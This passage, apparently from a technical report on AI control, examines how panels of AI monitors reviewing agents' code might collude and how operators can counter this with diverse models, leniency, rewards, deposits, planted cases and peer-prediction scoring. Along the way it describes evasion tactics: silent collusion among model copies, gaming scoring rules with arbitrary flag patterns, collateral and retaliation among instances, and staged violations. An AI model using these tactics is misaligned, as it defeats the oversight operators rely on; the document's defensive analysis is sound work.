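When the researchers explicitly told the agents to collude, one judge's average score rose from 3.4 to 6.4, so reading the reasoning can expose an agent that spells out its plan. The judges failed when the researchers had altered the model internally, and that failure does not show that the model was hiding anything.

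Copies of a pricing agent colluded without messages, as Anthropic's competing sellers did. But the copies saw each other's choices for hundreds of rounds and could adjust to them, whereas a fresh monitor gives one verdict and never learns what the others decided. Neither experiment shows that agents can collude in a single unseen choice. Riemer and colleagues want to certify pricing agents by the prices they actually set, in tests against copies of themselves and against other kinds of agent. This approach also supports judging monitors by their record on planted cases, with copies and with unlike models on the panel.

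### Mixing developers and adding simpler checks

An operator can build a panel from models with different developers and different training, along with checks that don't generate text. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they review, and notes that this is less common than just using a different model. The choice of model matters even with a single monitor. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and some graded models from their own company especially leniently.

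A different monitor is often a weaker one. For two reviewers that miss shares *a* and *b* of violations, the chance that both miss one is

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the hospital's best monitor misses 20%, and *SynthAVE*'s correlations apply. The operator has several candidates for the second place on the panel:

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the best monitor | Both miss |
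|---|---|---|---|
| Model from the same family | 20% | 0.53 | 12.5% |
| Equally good model from another family | 20% | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Weaker model from another family | 40% | 0.34 | 14.7% |
| Simple script | 60% | 0 | 12.0% |

For catching violations that monitors miss through honest mistakes, the weaker outsider is a worse choice than a second model from the best monitor's family. The outsider would have to miss no more than about 31% of violations to do as well. But if the whole family deliberately stays silent about a violation, the same-family pair always misses it, while an honest outsider still catches 60% of such violations and the script catches 40%.

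The script does surprisingly well given that it catches only two in five violations. It has no goals and can't guess what a peer will do. In the hospital's case, an ordinary test could expose the missing check, whatever the monitors reported, by logging in as one patient and requesting another patient's file. However, assuming a correlation of zero is optimistic, because scripts and models both tend to catch the most obvious faults. A script also finds only the faults its author thought of, and an agent that knows the script's rules can write code that satisfies them.

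Models from different developers may still have much in common, because developers train them on much of the same public text and sometimes on the output of each other's models. DeepSeek made the model in the pricing experiment by training Alibaba's Qwen on the output of a larger DeepSeek model. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as telling one to argue that every change is unsafe, is cheaper, but the results on prompts suggest that it adds little independence.

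The operator should therefore measure how alike the candidates are. If two monitors each miss 25% of 200 planted cases, both would miss about 12 or 13 of the same cases if their failures were independent, and about 24 if their failures had a correlation of 0.3, a difference large enough to notice. Besides the usual drawbacks of a varied pool, using several developers means sending the hospital's code to more outside companies.

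### Which adversaries diversity stops

Diversity among monitors is most valuable against a *goal-driven colluder*. If the goal comes from one developer's training, a model from another developer may not have it. One honest monitor is enough when a single flag sends the change to a person. The evidence for this is indirect because the studies measured shared errors, not shared goals.

A *reward-driven colluder* can predict a copy of itself better than a monitor unlike itself, so staying silent is riskier when the monitors differ. In the two-monitor example, silence stops being the higher-reward choice once the chance that both monitors choose the same way falls below 71%. The operator can also add a plain instruction not to collude, which worked on GPT-5.4 but not on the smaller model.

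With a *lenient monitor*, switching to a model from another family helps moderately. That model is less likely to share the agent's mistakes or favour the agent, but much of the leniency could remain because errors are also correlated across families.

For the *capable adversary*, the dispute between Drexler and his critics is unresolved. Kim and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar mistakes counts against relying on a mixture of the most advanced models. Scripts and human spot checks are less vulnerable to this kind of coordination because they don't reason as the models do, though a capable adversary may still find violations they miss.

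## Rewarding monitors for reporting their peers

When a panel is made up of dissimilar monitors, staying silent is risky because any one of them may report. An operator can increase that risk by making a report worth more to a monitor than silence. Competition authorities do this with companies that fix prices. Under a *leniency* programme, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment and the others pay fines, so each member has reason to fear that another will confess first.

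### The American reform of 1993

The US Department of Justice first offered leniency in 1978, and very few firms applied. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, explains that officials had wide discretion, so a firm couldn't know how much leniency it would get for confessing. In 1993 the department made full immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began. A firm that confessed later could still get immunity if the department didn't yet have enough evidence for a conviction. The immunity covered employees who cooperated, and from 1994 employees could also apply on their own. After these changes, applications rose more than tenfold.

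Cartel members have to coordinate and check on one another, so each collects evidence against the rest. Leniency gives them a reason to hand that evidence to the authority. It can also make a cartel unstable even when expected fines are smaller than the whole gain, and so too small to make the cartel unprofitable, because the authority only has to ensure that one member does better by leaving. Spagnolo therefore wants the entire benefit to go to the first member that reports, because this puts each member's interest most at odds with the group's.

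The history of the 1978 programme suggests that an operator should write the terms into every monitor's instructions, including what a report earns and which reports qualify. A monitor that has to guess how generous the operator will be might not report, just as firms facing similar uncertainty stayed away from the programme.

### How large the reward must be

Immunity may not be enough, because a firm that confesses gives up its share of all future collusion. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, calculate what it needs in return. Suppose a firm earns *K* per round by colluding, after subtracting the fines it expects. It earns *H* by competing honestly, and *X* in a round in which it cheats its partner. With the discount factor *d* from the repeated game, the smallest reward that makes it confess is

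*d*/(1 − *d*) × (*K* − *H*) − (*X* − *K*).

The first part is the future profit the firm loses. The second is the extra profit it makes by undercutting its partner in the round when it confesses.

*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment whose figures fit the formula. Two sellers each earned 180 points by colluding or 100 by competing, and a seller who cheated on the other earned 296. The authority had a 10% chance each round of catching a cartel and fined each member 200 points, so *K* is 160.

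| Discount factor *d* | Smallest reward that breaks the cartel |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | None, immunity is more than enough |
| 0.7 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 204 |
| 0.95 | 1,004 |

Fines without any leniency break the cartel if *d* is below about 0.66, and adding immunity without a reward raises that threshold only to about 0.69. More patient colluders need a positive reward for reporting, and a very large one if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Resetting memories and drawing monitors at random shortens those dealings, so an operator who already does both can offer a smaller reward.

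According to Aubert and colleagues, Spagnolo proposes to fund the reward by giving the first reporter the fines paid by all the others. The authority then spends nothing on rewards, and if the fines are high enough, no cartel forms.

### What happened to real cartels

The tenfold rise in leniency applications doesn't prove that leniency deters cartels. Nobody can count the cartels it prevented, and a programme that deterred every cartel would receive no applications.

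In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) modelled how cartels form and break up to predict how the number of discoveries should change if leniency worked, then compared the predictions with every cartel case the US authorities had brought over 20 years. If a reform makes detection easier, discoveries should jump at first. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall, because there are fewer left to find. Miller's results were consistent with both effects. Bigoni and colleagues note that a similar study by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its first leniency programme in 1996. They also point out that such methods only work for policies that some government has tried, and don't show what happened to prices.

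Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, studied when members of European cartels confessed. Opening an investigation made confessions more frequent in other markets where one of the suspects was also colluding, but not in the market under investigation. An operator who catches a long-running monitor covering for one agent could therefore offer immunity to everyone else the monitor has worked with, and only then check those cases itself. Fresh monitors have no past collusion to confess and can report only the violation in front of them, so a programme for them depends more on rewards than on amnesty.

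### Where immunity without a reward backfired

Laboratory experiments can count both the cartels that form and those that break up. In *Blowing the Whistle*, Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) put participants in groups of three sellers who met only once. The sellers could discuss prices before setting them, at the risk of a fine of 10% of revenue. Giving reporters immunity led to fewer cartels than fines alone. Paying reporters a share of the other sellers' fines should in theory have deterred every cartel, but it led to more cartels than fines alone. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008) object that a single meeting probably makes leniency towards reporters look more effective than it is. In their experiment, the same three sellers stayed together, and leniency reduced cartels and prices but did not stop convicted cartels from forming again.

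The experiment by Bigoni and colleagues comes closer to a monitor's situation, because participants could report in secret before their partner saw what they had done. The 390 participants, in Stockholm and Rome, played in pairs. Each played only one version of the game, and some were assigned to extra versions. After every round, there was a 15% chance that all pairs would be reshuffled. The competitive price was 3, and the most profitable joint price was 9.

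| | No law | Fines only | Immunity for a sole reporter | Immunity plus the partner's fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in a cartel, average per round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance per round that a cartel member reports | Reports not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price in cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Fines without leniency led to fewer cartels, but those that formed charged more, and the average price rose. Participants whose partner had undercut them reported the cartel 29% of the time, even though they had to pay the fine themselves. This threat seems to have deterred partners from undercutting. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, the average price in cartels fell from 5.0 to 3.6 among the participants in Rome. A power to report can therefore help colluders discipline each other. Among AI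 monitors, one instance could threaten to report another's past silence unless the other stays silent again. If the rule punishes both without exception, the threatened monitor can't avoid punishment by confessing first.

Immunity cut the number of cartels by more than half compared with fines, but left the average price about where it was with no law. The surviving cartels were stable, probably because a member who cheated and reported could expect a long price war. An operator therefore can't judge a programme only by counting colluding pairs, because it can break up most of them and still leave about as many serious violations unreported if each remaining pair hides more of them.

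Only the reward brought prices well below what they were with no law. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same round the cartels formed. Participants tried to form cartels in 48% of opportunities, compared with 38% under immunity alone, but mostly to trap a partner and collect the fine.

In theory, colluders could also exploit such a reward by taking turns to report each other. By Aubert and colleagues' formula, two sellers in this experiment would profit from doing so if the reward exceeded 160 points. The reward was 200, but no pair did it. The participants could exchange only proposed prices, which made such a deal hard to arrange, whereas AI instances with a private channel could arrange it in one message.

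A later experiment helps explain why immunity worked better than the formula predicts. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) found that a high fine combined with leniency deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering one itself. Participants stayed out because they didn't trust their partners. Monitors may lack this distrust, especially if they are copies of one model, so the operator shouldn't count on immunity working as well on them.

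Bigoni and colleagues also tested the American rule that denies immunity to the cartel's instigator. Deterrence stayed the same but prices rose. In a two-member cartel, the rule lets only one member report with immunity, which makes the instigator a safer partner. An operator should therefore let a monitor report a deal it proposed itself.

### When a report pays for a monitor

The evidence from cartels leads to a general condition. A monitor that cares only about its own rewards will report a peer if

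reward + penalty avoided > share of the collusive gain + expected retaliation.

This expands the earlier inequality for silence, *λL* + *G* > *R*, which combined the reward and the penalty in *R* and did not include retaliation.

| Term | For an AI monitor | How the operator can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Points added to its score, in training or when the operator decides which monitors to keep using | Pay more for a confirmed report |
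| Penalty avoided | The points it would lose for a cover-up, multiplied by the chance that the cover-up comes to light | Raise the penalty, plant more cases, repeat more reviews |
| Share of the gain | The favour it gets from the overseen agent, plus any value it places on the violation itself | Cut the ways of returning a favour |
| Expected retaliation | What peers can do to it, multiplied by the chance that they find out who reported | Hide the reporter, end repeated dealings |

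Offering a model points is useful only if the points affect its behavior. The examples here assume that they do. Whether language models respond to such rewards is a separate question.

Suppose the overseen agent loses 40 points if the monitor reports it, so it would offer favours worth up to 40 to prevent a report. If a quarter of that value reaches the monitor, the monitor gains up to 10 by staying silent. Peers identify a reporter half the time and can then take 8 points from it, so the expected loss from retaliation is 4. The penalty for a cover-up is 20, and the operator's own checks discover 30% of cover-ups, so reporting avoids an expected penalty of 6. The reward for reporting must therefore exceed 10 + 4 − 6 = 8.

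Suppose a second monitor has also seen the violation. If the first monitor thinks there is a 50% chance that the second will report it, the chance of discovery rises from 30% to 65%, and the expected penalty from 6 to 13. A reward of just over 1 is then enough to make reporting worthwhile. Once the first monitor puts the chance at 60%, the expected penalty is 14.4, and immunity alone is enough. Leniency therefore gives monitors a stronger reason to report when they suspect each other, without the operator having to increase the reward.

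Each additional witness also raises the total amount needed to keep a violation secret. Aubert and colleagues recommend offering bounties to a firm's employees as well as to the firm. Only the first employee to report gets the bounty, but any of them could claim it, so a colluding firm has to pay the full amount to everyone who knows. An overseen agent faces the same problem with a panel of monitors. If it can offer at most 10 in total and three monitors know of the violation, it can offer them about 3.3 each on average. Ignoring penalties and retaliation, a reward of 3.4 is then enough to get at least one of them to report, whereas a single monitor would need more than 10.

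Spagnolo's rule of rewarding only the first reporter suits parties that can't predict each other. It suits copies of one model less well, because they tend to make the same choice, and rewarding their matching reports takes far fewer points than rewarding a lone one. Isolated monitors whose verdicts go out in batches also have no clear first reporter. The operator can reward all of them, as long as the total reward for a violation is less than the overseen agent loses for it, so that staging violations brings no net gain. If the agent loses 40 points and there are three monitors, each can get at most 13 points.

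Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding AI agents more for early reports than for late or incomplete ones. They also propose dedicated whistleblower agents that the operator rewards specifically for exposing others. Monitors are already meant to expose others, so for them this proposal amounts to being scored on confirmed violations.

### Paying the reporter from the others' deposits

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned Spagnolo's idea into a working scheme for groups of AI agents that control robots. Every agent puts down a deposit when it joins and forfeits it if it is found to have colluded. The first agent to report a cartel with valid evidence receives the deposits of all the other members. An agent that reports also puts down a second deposit, which it loses if the report is false.

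If *n* agents collude, the reporter receives *n* − 1 deposits. Liu and colleagues want this to be at least as much as one agent could earn from collusion, and they assume the worst case, in which the colluders take every task. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each worth 10 points after costs, and nobody skips any work. Two colluders who take everything earn 500 each. The reporter gets one deposit, so the deposit must be at least 500. Five colluders earn only 200 each, and the reporter gets four deposits, so 50 is enough. In general, the deposit must be at least

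1,000 / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

| Colluders | Each earns | Deposits the reporter receives | Smallest sufficient deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 3 | 333 | 2 | 167 |
| 5 | 200 | 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 11 |

The operator doesn't know the size of the group in advance, so it has to set the deposit for the smallest possible group, which is two, such as a monitor and the agent it oversees.

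The figure of 500 is cautious because it compares the reward with everything a colluder earns, including the 100 it would earn if ten agents shared the work honestly. Collusion between two agents adds only 400 for each. But 500 is too low if the agents also collude by skipping work. If both skip 20 tasks and save 5 points on each, they each gain another 100, and the deposit has to rise to 600. Liu and colleagues include this saving in their full formula but leave it out of the simple bound they recommend. The saving matters for monitors because approving a change without reading it avoids most of the effort of a review.

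An agent earns a reward only if it reports the collusion before any damage is done. It must name the colluders and their plan, and the system's manager then watches whether they carry it out. This stops an agent from profiting from the collusion and then collecting a reward for reporting it. In code review, the deadline is when the change goes live.

### Collateral among the colluders

Colluders can respond with deposits of their own. Before they start, each gives collateral to an intermediary they all trust, and anyone who reports loses it to the rest. If the collateral exceeds *n* − 1 times the operator's deposit, a reporter whose identity is known loses more than it gains. For the pair in the example, 501 points are enough. If the operator doubles its deposit to 1,000, the pair can double its collateral, so the operator can't solve the problem by raising the deposit.

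The scheme therefore depends on anonymity, because a group that doesn't know who reported can't take that member's collateral. The reporter signs with a *ring signature*, which proves that a member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. It also appears to lose its deposit along with the others, but gets the money back through an anonymous account. According to Liu and colleagues, an observer of a system of ten agents then has only a one in ten chance of guessing who reported.

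That figure holds for an outsider. A fellow colluder knows that it didn't send the report itself, and if only the colluders knew of the plan, it can also rule out every agent outside the group. Its chance of guessing the reporter is then one in four in a group of five, and in a pair it can be certain. The signature therefore protects the reporter least in a pair, which is also where the deposit has to be largest.

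The colluders could also agree that everyone forfeits their collateral to an outside party after any report. The reporter would then lose their collateral even if nobody could tell who made the report. Liu and colleagues' proof covers only colluders who have to single out the reporter.

Isolation is a better defence for AI monitors. Liu and colleagues let their agents communicate freely, and agents can use collateral only if they have a channel to negotiate it, something of value to hand over and someone to hold it. Monitors whose only points are stored in the operator's software have none of these. They could still use future favours as a kind of collateral, but a fresh monitor can't.

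### What the tests of the scheme show

The simulation had ten agents that worked for 1,000 time steps and earned 100 points per task. Two to five of them colluded, either by leaving tasks to one another or by blocking the way of agents outside the group. In the worst case, two agents that blocked others reduced the share of completed tasks from 70.5% to 62.3%, and a valid report brought it back to 70.5%. Liu and colleagues built the reporter into that part of the experiment, so it shows that the payments work as intended once somebody reports, but it doesn't test whether a model would report.

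Tests of the models' own choices are more useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 decided whether to collude under different deposits, and Liu and colleagues removed parts of the scheme in turn:

| Deposit | Model | Missing part | Agents colluding under the full scheme | Agents colluding without that part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | GPT-5.4 | Reward | 53% | 67% |
| 1,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Anonymity | 63% | 85% |
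| 4,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reward | Near 0% | 53% |

Without a deposit, all agents colluded, whichever model controlled them. With the whole scheme in place and the models' randomness switched off, Gemini stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the highest randomness, collusion fell near zero in all three models only with a deposit between 3,000 and 4,000. In the last row, DeepSeek without a reward unexpectedly colluded more at very high deposits than at somewhat lower ones. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that penalties can't deter collusion for long without rewards, but the increase appeared in only one of three models and may be specific to it.

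These deposits are much smaller than the theory requires. The simple bound requires a deposit of 50,000 points for 1,000 tasks worth 100 points each, ignoring the cost of the work. That bound is conservative because the simulated colluders never took everything. Still, such a large gap suggests that the models may have reacted to the mention of a penalty without working out whether collusion was profitable. If so, rewording the prompt could change the results as much as changing the deposit.

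Liu and colleagues also compare their scheme with two defences that detect attacks after they begin. Their scheme scores 100% on all eight sets of exam-style questions, while one of the other defences fell to 43% during an attack on one set and recovered to 84%. A score of 100% means that the agents did as well as a group that nobody attacked, even if that group gets a third of its answers wrong. The researchers reason that the incentives stop the attack from starting, but an experiment without an attack would also produce a uniform 100%, so the score doesn't measure resistance to one. An attacker that ignores deposits would test the claim, but these scores contain no sign of such an attacker.

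In a small physical test, two robot arms competed for blocks while a robot car stood by. Without the scheme, the models negotiated, and one arm got the car to block the other. With the scheme, the models declared that they wouldn't collude, and several offered to report others. These declarations are weak evidence of honesty, though, because a colluding model would make them too.

All of this assumes that agents follow the rules unless they benefit from breaking them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may work less well against irrational or malicious agents, or when agents have strong ways to coordinate outside it.

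### Price cuts and cloud contracts

Two older designs avoid some of these difficulties. Banerjee's two-stage rule of 2023 relies on pricing programs dropping their prices, since they can't write a confession. Idowu and colleagues cite his work for the principle behind the rule. The first agent to leave a collusive pattern keeps or improves its earnings while the others are penalized, so each does better by leaving first. The rule suits simple learning programs because it doesn't need an informant who can explain what happened.

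For monitors, the closest equivalent to a price is the rate at which they flag violations. Suppose two monitors have approved everything from one agent for months, and then one of them starts flagging the agent's work. The operator could treat the change as a confession and waive that monitor's penalty for its earlier approvals. But a monitor could get the waiver by flagging at random, so a person would still have to confirm the flags.

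In 2017, Dong and colleagues designed contracts for a customer who pays two cloud companies to run the same calculation and compares their answers. The companies could avoid the work by agreeing on a made-up answer. Under the first contract, both leave a deposit. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation, and an honest company receives the cheater's deposit minus the cost of the repeat. If the calculation costs 4 and the repeat costs 3, a company earns more by breaking the deal and doing the calculation once the deposit exceeds 7.

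The companies can respond with their own contract, which fines either of them for failing to return the agreed false answer. The customer can then offer a third contract, the traitor's contract, to the first company that informs it of the collusion. That company openly returns the false answer, so it keeps its side of the deal, and secretly gives the customer the correct one. The customer waives its penalty for the false answer. Liu and colleagues protect a reporter by hiding its identity, which doesn't work when there are only two parties. The traitor's contract works in that case because the partner may know who informed but can't show a breach of their agreement. It would not help if the two companies had agreed to forfeit their collateral whenever the customer found out.

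An operator could copy this by letting a monitor send an open approval to the agent's side and a secret flag to a person, who then holds back the change, citing an unrelated reason. The first contract is harder to apply to monitors, because honest monitors can disagree about a change, whereas a calculation has one right answer. If two monitors each wrongly flag 5% of innocent changes, and their errors are independent, their verdicts will differ on 9.5% of innocent changes. Taking a deposit at every disagreement would mostly punish honest mistakes. The operator should reserve large penalties for failures on planted cases that the monitor has shown it can recognise, and for cover-ups for which there is other evidence.

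### Which colluders respond to a reward

Rewards should work best against a *reward-driven colluder*. The theory, the experiments with students and the tests of the three language models all support this, though none involved a monitor reviewing another agent's work. The operator needs to set the stake for the smallest possible group and prevent the colluders from holding collateral. Immunity alone is less effective, especially for monitors that deal with each other for a long time.

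A *lenient monitor* has made no deal, so it has nothing to confess in exchange for immunity. Awarding it points for confirmed violations may make it search more carefully, but may also make it flag more innocent work.

A practical reward alone will not persuade a *goal-driven colluder* to report its peers, because a reward large enough to outweigh its goal would give all the other monitors an incentive to stage violations and collect it. Rewards can still expose the colluder by motivating reward-driven monitors on the same panel to report it, so it can safely collude only with instances that share its goal.

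A capable adversary could also exploit the scheme by reporting minor violations to build a good record while staying silent about the one that matters. Its score wouldn't reveal the omission, so the operator shouldn't rely on rewards to stop such an adversary. But rewards do make the adversary's plan depend on every other instance that sees the violation also staying silent.

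## Checking reports and protecting those who make them

An operator who rewards reports will also receive false ones. Some are attempts to earn the reward, but most may be honest mistakes, because collusion is probably rare.

### Why most reports of a rare offence are false

Suppose 10 of 10,000 reviews involve collusion. Monitors report 80% of these and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. That makes 8 true reports and about 100 false ones, so only about 7% of the reports are true. For half the reports to be true, the monitors would have to cut their false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.08%.

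A second check on every reported case helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table uses the same assumed error rates for both checks.

| | True reports left | False reports left | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report only | 8.0 | 99.9 | 7% |
| Confirmed by an independent second check | 6.4 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Confirmed by a second check whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first | 6.9 | 30.7 | 18% |

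A copy of the first monitor would therefore be a poor second check. A person would be better and could manage the workload, since 108 reports are about 1% of all reviews. One unconfirmed report is too weak a basis for a penalty, but it is a good reason to check the review, because a reported review is 74 times as likely to involve collusion as an average one.

Idowu and colleagues warn that reports from AI informers may take more work to check than reports from humans. A person can hand over emails, but an AI agent may offer only a summary or a probability, and many such reports could overwhelm whoever has to verify them. The operator can require evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the reporter. At the hospital, a monitor that reports a missing access check could supply a short script that logs in as one patient and opens another's file. The script would prove the violation, but it wouldn't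 prove that an earlier monitor covered it up, because that monitor may have missed it.

### When a false accusation pays

A deposit on each report, as in the scheme for robots, can make lying unprofitable. Let *r* be the reward, *D* the deposit and *p* the chance that the operator accepts a false report. A liar gains *r* with probability *p* and loses *D* otherwise, so lying pays if

*p* > *D*/(*r* + *D*).

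With a deposit of 1,000 and a reward of 4,000, lying pays once the operator accepts more than 20% of false reports.

Honest monitors face the same odds. If only 7% of their reports are true and the operator judges every case correctly, they lose about 630 points per report on average. They would do better to keep quiet, and a larger deposit deters them even more.

The operator can solve this by keeping the deposit only when it can show that a monitor invented the evidence, and returning it when a report is merely wrong or unproven. If *f* is the chance of exposing an invented report, a monitor gains by lying when *p*/*f* exceeds *D*/*r*. In the example, the operator has to expose lies at least four times as often as it accepts them. Honest monitors still gain as long as the operator wrongly treats fewer than about 30% of their reports as inventions. The operator can also accept tips with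 no deposit or reward, and use them only to decide where to look.

### Staged collusion

Two agents can also earn rewards from real violations if one commits a violation, the other reports it, and they swap roles the next time. Idowu and colleagues draw this concern from Banerjee's work on pricing programs. They conclude that the reward has to be high enough to break up collusion without making reporting the most profitable activity in the system.

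As in the earlier examples, a pair that stages a violation loses points overall if the reward for reporting it is smaller than the offender's penalty, say 40 points. This limit on the reward works only if the penalty affects the pair, and a penalty has no effect on an instance that is about to shut down. The operator should therefore enter rewards and penalties in the same lasting record, such as the one for each combination of model and instructions.

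Random assignment allows a higher cap on the reward. If three monitors are drawn from a pool of 20, the offender's partner is on the panel only 15% of the time, but the offender loses 40 points whenever any panel member reports it. Staging an offense then benefits the pair only if 15% of the reward exceeds 40 points, so the reward must be above 267. If the whole pool shares its rewards, the cap on the total reward stays at 40.

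Staged reports should also stand out in the records, because a staging pair's confirmed reports are mostly about each other, while an honest monitor's are spread over many agents. The pair also has an incentive to stage trivial violations that carry light penalties, so the reward should depend on how much harm the violation could have done.

### Scoring monitors on planted cases

Planted cases let the operator score a monitor directly. The operator also needs to include changes it knows are clean, or a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score. The operator's software must withdraw each planted change before it goes live.

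A monitor can give a probability instead of a yes or no. The operator then deducts the square of the difference between that probability and the truth, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean change. If a monitor estimates a 70% chance of a violation and reports that figure, its expected loss is 0.21 points. The expected loss would rise to 0.30 if it reported 100%, and to 0.70 if it reported 0%. Economists call a formula a *proper scoring rule* if an honest estimate gets the best expected score, as it does here.

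Planted cases are a strong deterrent because real violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 changes contain a real violation and the operator plants 100 more. If a monitor finds a violation and can't tell whether it is real, there is a 91% chance that it was planted. Covering it up is worthwhile only if the gain from a real cover-up is more than ten times the penalty for failing a planted case.

Occasional silence takes longer to detect. A monitor that stays silent about one violation in five, and otherwise never errs, passes 10 planted cases in a row 11% of the time and 20 in a row about 1%. But a monitor that stays silent only to protect one agent, or to let one particular violation through, can report every planted case unless the cases include that agent or that kind of violation.

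### Peer prediction when nobody knows the truth

For most reviews, the operator never learns the right verdict. It can compare two monitors' verdicts on the same change, but rewarding them for agreeing doesn't work. Suppose 5% of changes contain a violation, and each monitor catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of clean changes, with independent errors. Each gets one point when the verdicts match. Honest monitors agree 89% of the time. If both always answer "no violation", they agree every time without having to read the code.

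Even if the other monitor reports honestly, a monitor that sees an apparent violation scores higher by approving the change than by flagging it. The other monitor has only a 39% chance of flagging the same change, because many flags are false alarms, so approving earns an average of 0.61 points and flagging earns 0.39.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004 draft; 2005 journal article) offers a way to make honest answers pay. Their method, *peer prediction*, treats each report as a forecast of another rater's report and applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast. In the example, a flag counts as a forecast that the other monitor will flag the change with a probability of 39%, and an approval as a forecast of 6%. If the score is one minus the squared error, a monitor earns:

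| | The other monitor flags | The other monitor approves |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Approve | 0.11 | 1.00 |

A monitor that has seen a violation now expects 0.76 points for flagging it and 0.65 for approving it. One that has seen nothing expects 0.95 for approving and 0.83 for flagging. Honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither monitor gains by lying while the other is honest. But it is also an equilibrium for both monitors to always approve, which gives each almost exactly 1 point per review, compared with an average of 0.93 for honesty. The operator also has to know the error rates in advance to calculate the forecasts.

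Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, consider a related problem in online courses, where students grade each other's assignments and nobody can observe the right grade or how carefully a student read the work. They reward two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtract the rate at which their answers match on different items. Monitors that always approve match on everything, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Honest monitors in the example match on 89% of shared changes and 84% of different ones, so they score about 0.05. A monitor that sees a violation expects to gain 0.31 by flagging it and lose 0.31 by approving it. The operator no longer needs to know the error rates, and blind approval no longer earns the highest reward.

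Monitors can still beat this scoring rule by agreeing to flag changes based on an irrelevant feature. If both flag every change whose line count ends in 7, they match on all shared changes and on 82% of different ones, which earns 0.18, more than three times the honest score. They would flag about 10% of changes, close to the honest rate of 9%, so the number of flags wouldn't reveal the collusion. Copies of one model might settle on such a pattern without exchanging a message. They would also earn full marks for violations that they all overlook.

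*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method that addresses another weakness, the pull towards the majority answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the highest scores go to answers that are more common than people predicted. If monitors expect 5% of their colleagues to flag a change and 15% do, flagging earns a high score even though most monitors approved. This helps a monitor that believes it is in the minority, but a panel of three is too small for such percentages to mean much.

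All these methods reward consistency between monitors, so the operator has to tie the rewards to the truth. Instead of comparing a monitor's report with a second monitor's, it can sometimes compare it with the known answer to a planted case or with a person's verdict, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. As long as monitors can't tell which reviews are checked this way, they will lose points by following a rule based on line counts.

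### Acting on reports without exposing the reporter

Even a true report can be dangerous for the monitor that makes it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) studies a principal who relies on a monitor's messages to decide when to intervene against an agent, while the agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor. If the principal intervenes after every report and at no other time, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor reported it. The agent can then threaten to retaliate if the principal intervenes, and the monitor stops reporting. A 2013 draft, *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, calls this "silent corruption", which looks the same to the principal as good behavior.

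They propose that the operator sometimes intervene without a report and sometimes not act on one, so that an intervention is weaker evidence that a monitor reported. Suppose a monitor loses 20 points whenever the agent retaliates, and the agent retaliates after every intervention. The operator secretly awards 10 points for a true report, whether or not it intervenes.

| Intervenes after a report | Intervenes without one | Extra retaliation a reporter expects | Does the monitor report? |
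|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | No |
| 100% | 1% | 19.8 | No |
| 60% | 20% | 8 | Yes |

The second row shows that a few random interventions barely help, because a guilty agent still has good reason to suspect a report. In the third, the agent can no longer punish only the monitors that talked. To keep its threat credible, it has to retaliate after one in five reviews even if the monitor stayed silent, which is a heavy burden if retaliating also hurts the agent. The drawback for the operator is a weaker response to violations. A violation raises the chance of an intervention by only 40 percentage points, so with a penalty of 40 points, it raises the agent's expected penalty by 16 points. That is still better than the first row, where the monitor stays silent and a violation doesn't raise the expected penalty at all.

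Muço (2019) examines the same idea in government audits. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, she asks whether random audits encourage whistleblowing by giving informers plausible deniability and a better chance of being heard.

An operator of AI agents can protect a monitor without letting violations through. The agent can only react to what it notices, so a person can quietly repair the hospital's code after the agent finishes its task. The operator could also intervene without a report, for example by holding back some clean changes for a day. Delaying 20% of 10,000 changes would be a nuisance, and is worth it only for long-running agents that see what happens to their work and can identify their monitors.

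In their 2014 working paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel also advise introducing such a policy by getting monitors to complain first and then scaling up enforcement, while holding constant how much an intervention reveals about whether a monitor reported. The operator could start by intervening after 6% of reports and 2% of other reviews, so that a reporter risks less than one extra point, and then raise both rates together to 60% and 20%. If reports become rarer as the rates rise, either the agents are behaving better or the monitors have become afraid. The operator can use planted cases to tell which, because frightened monitors will stop reporting those as well.

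### What retaliation means among AI instances

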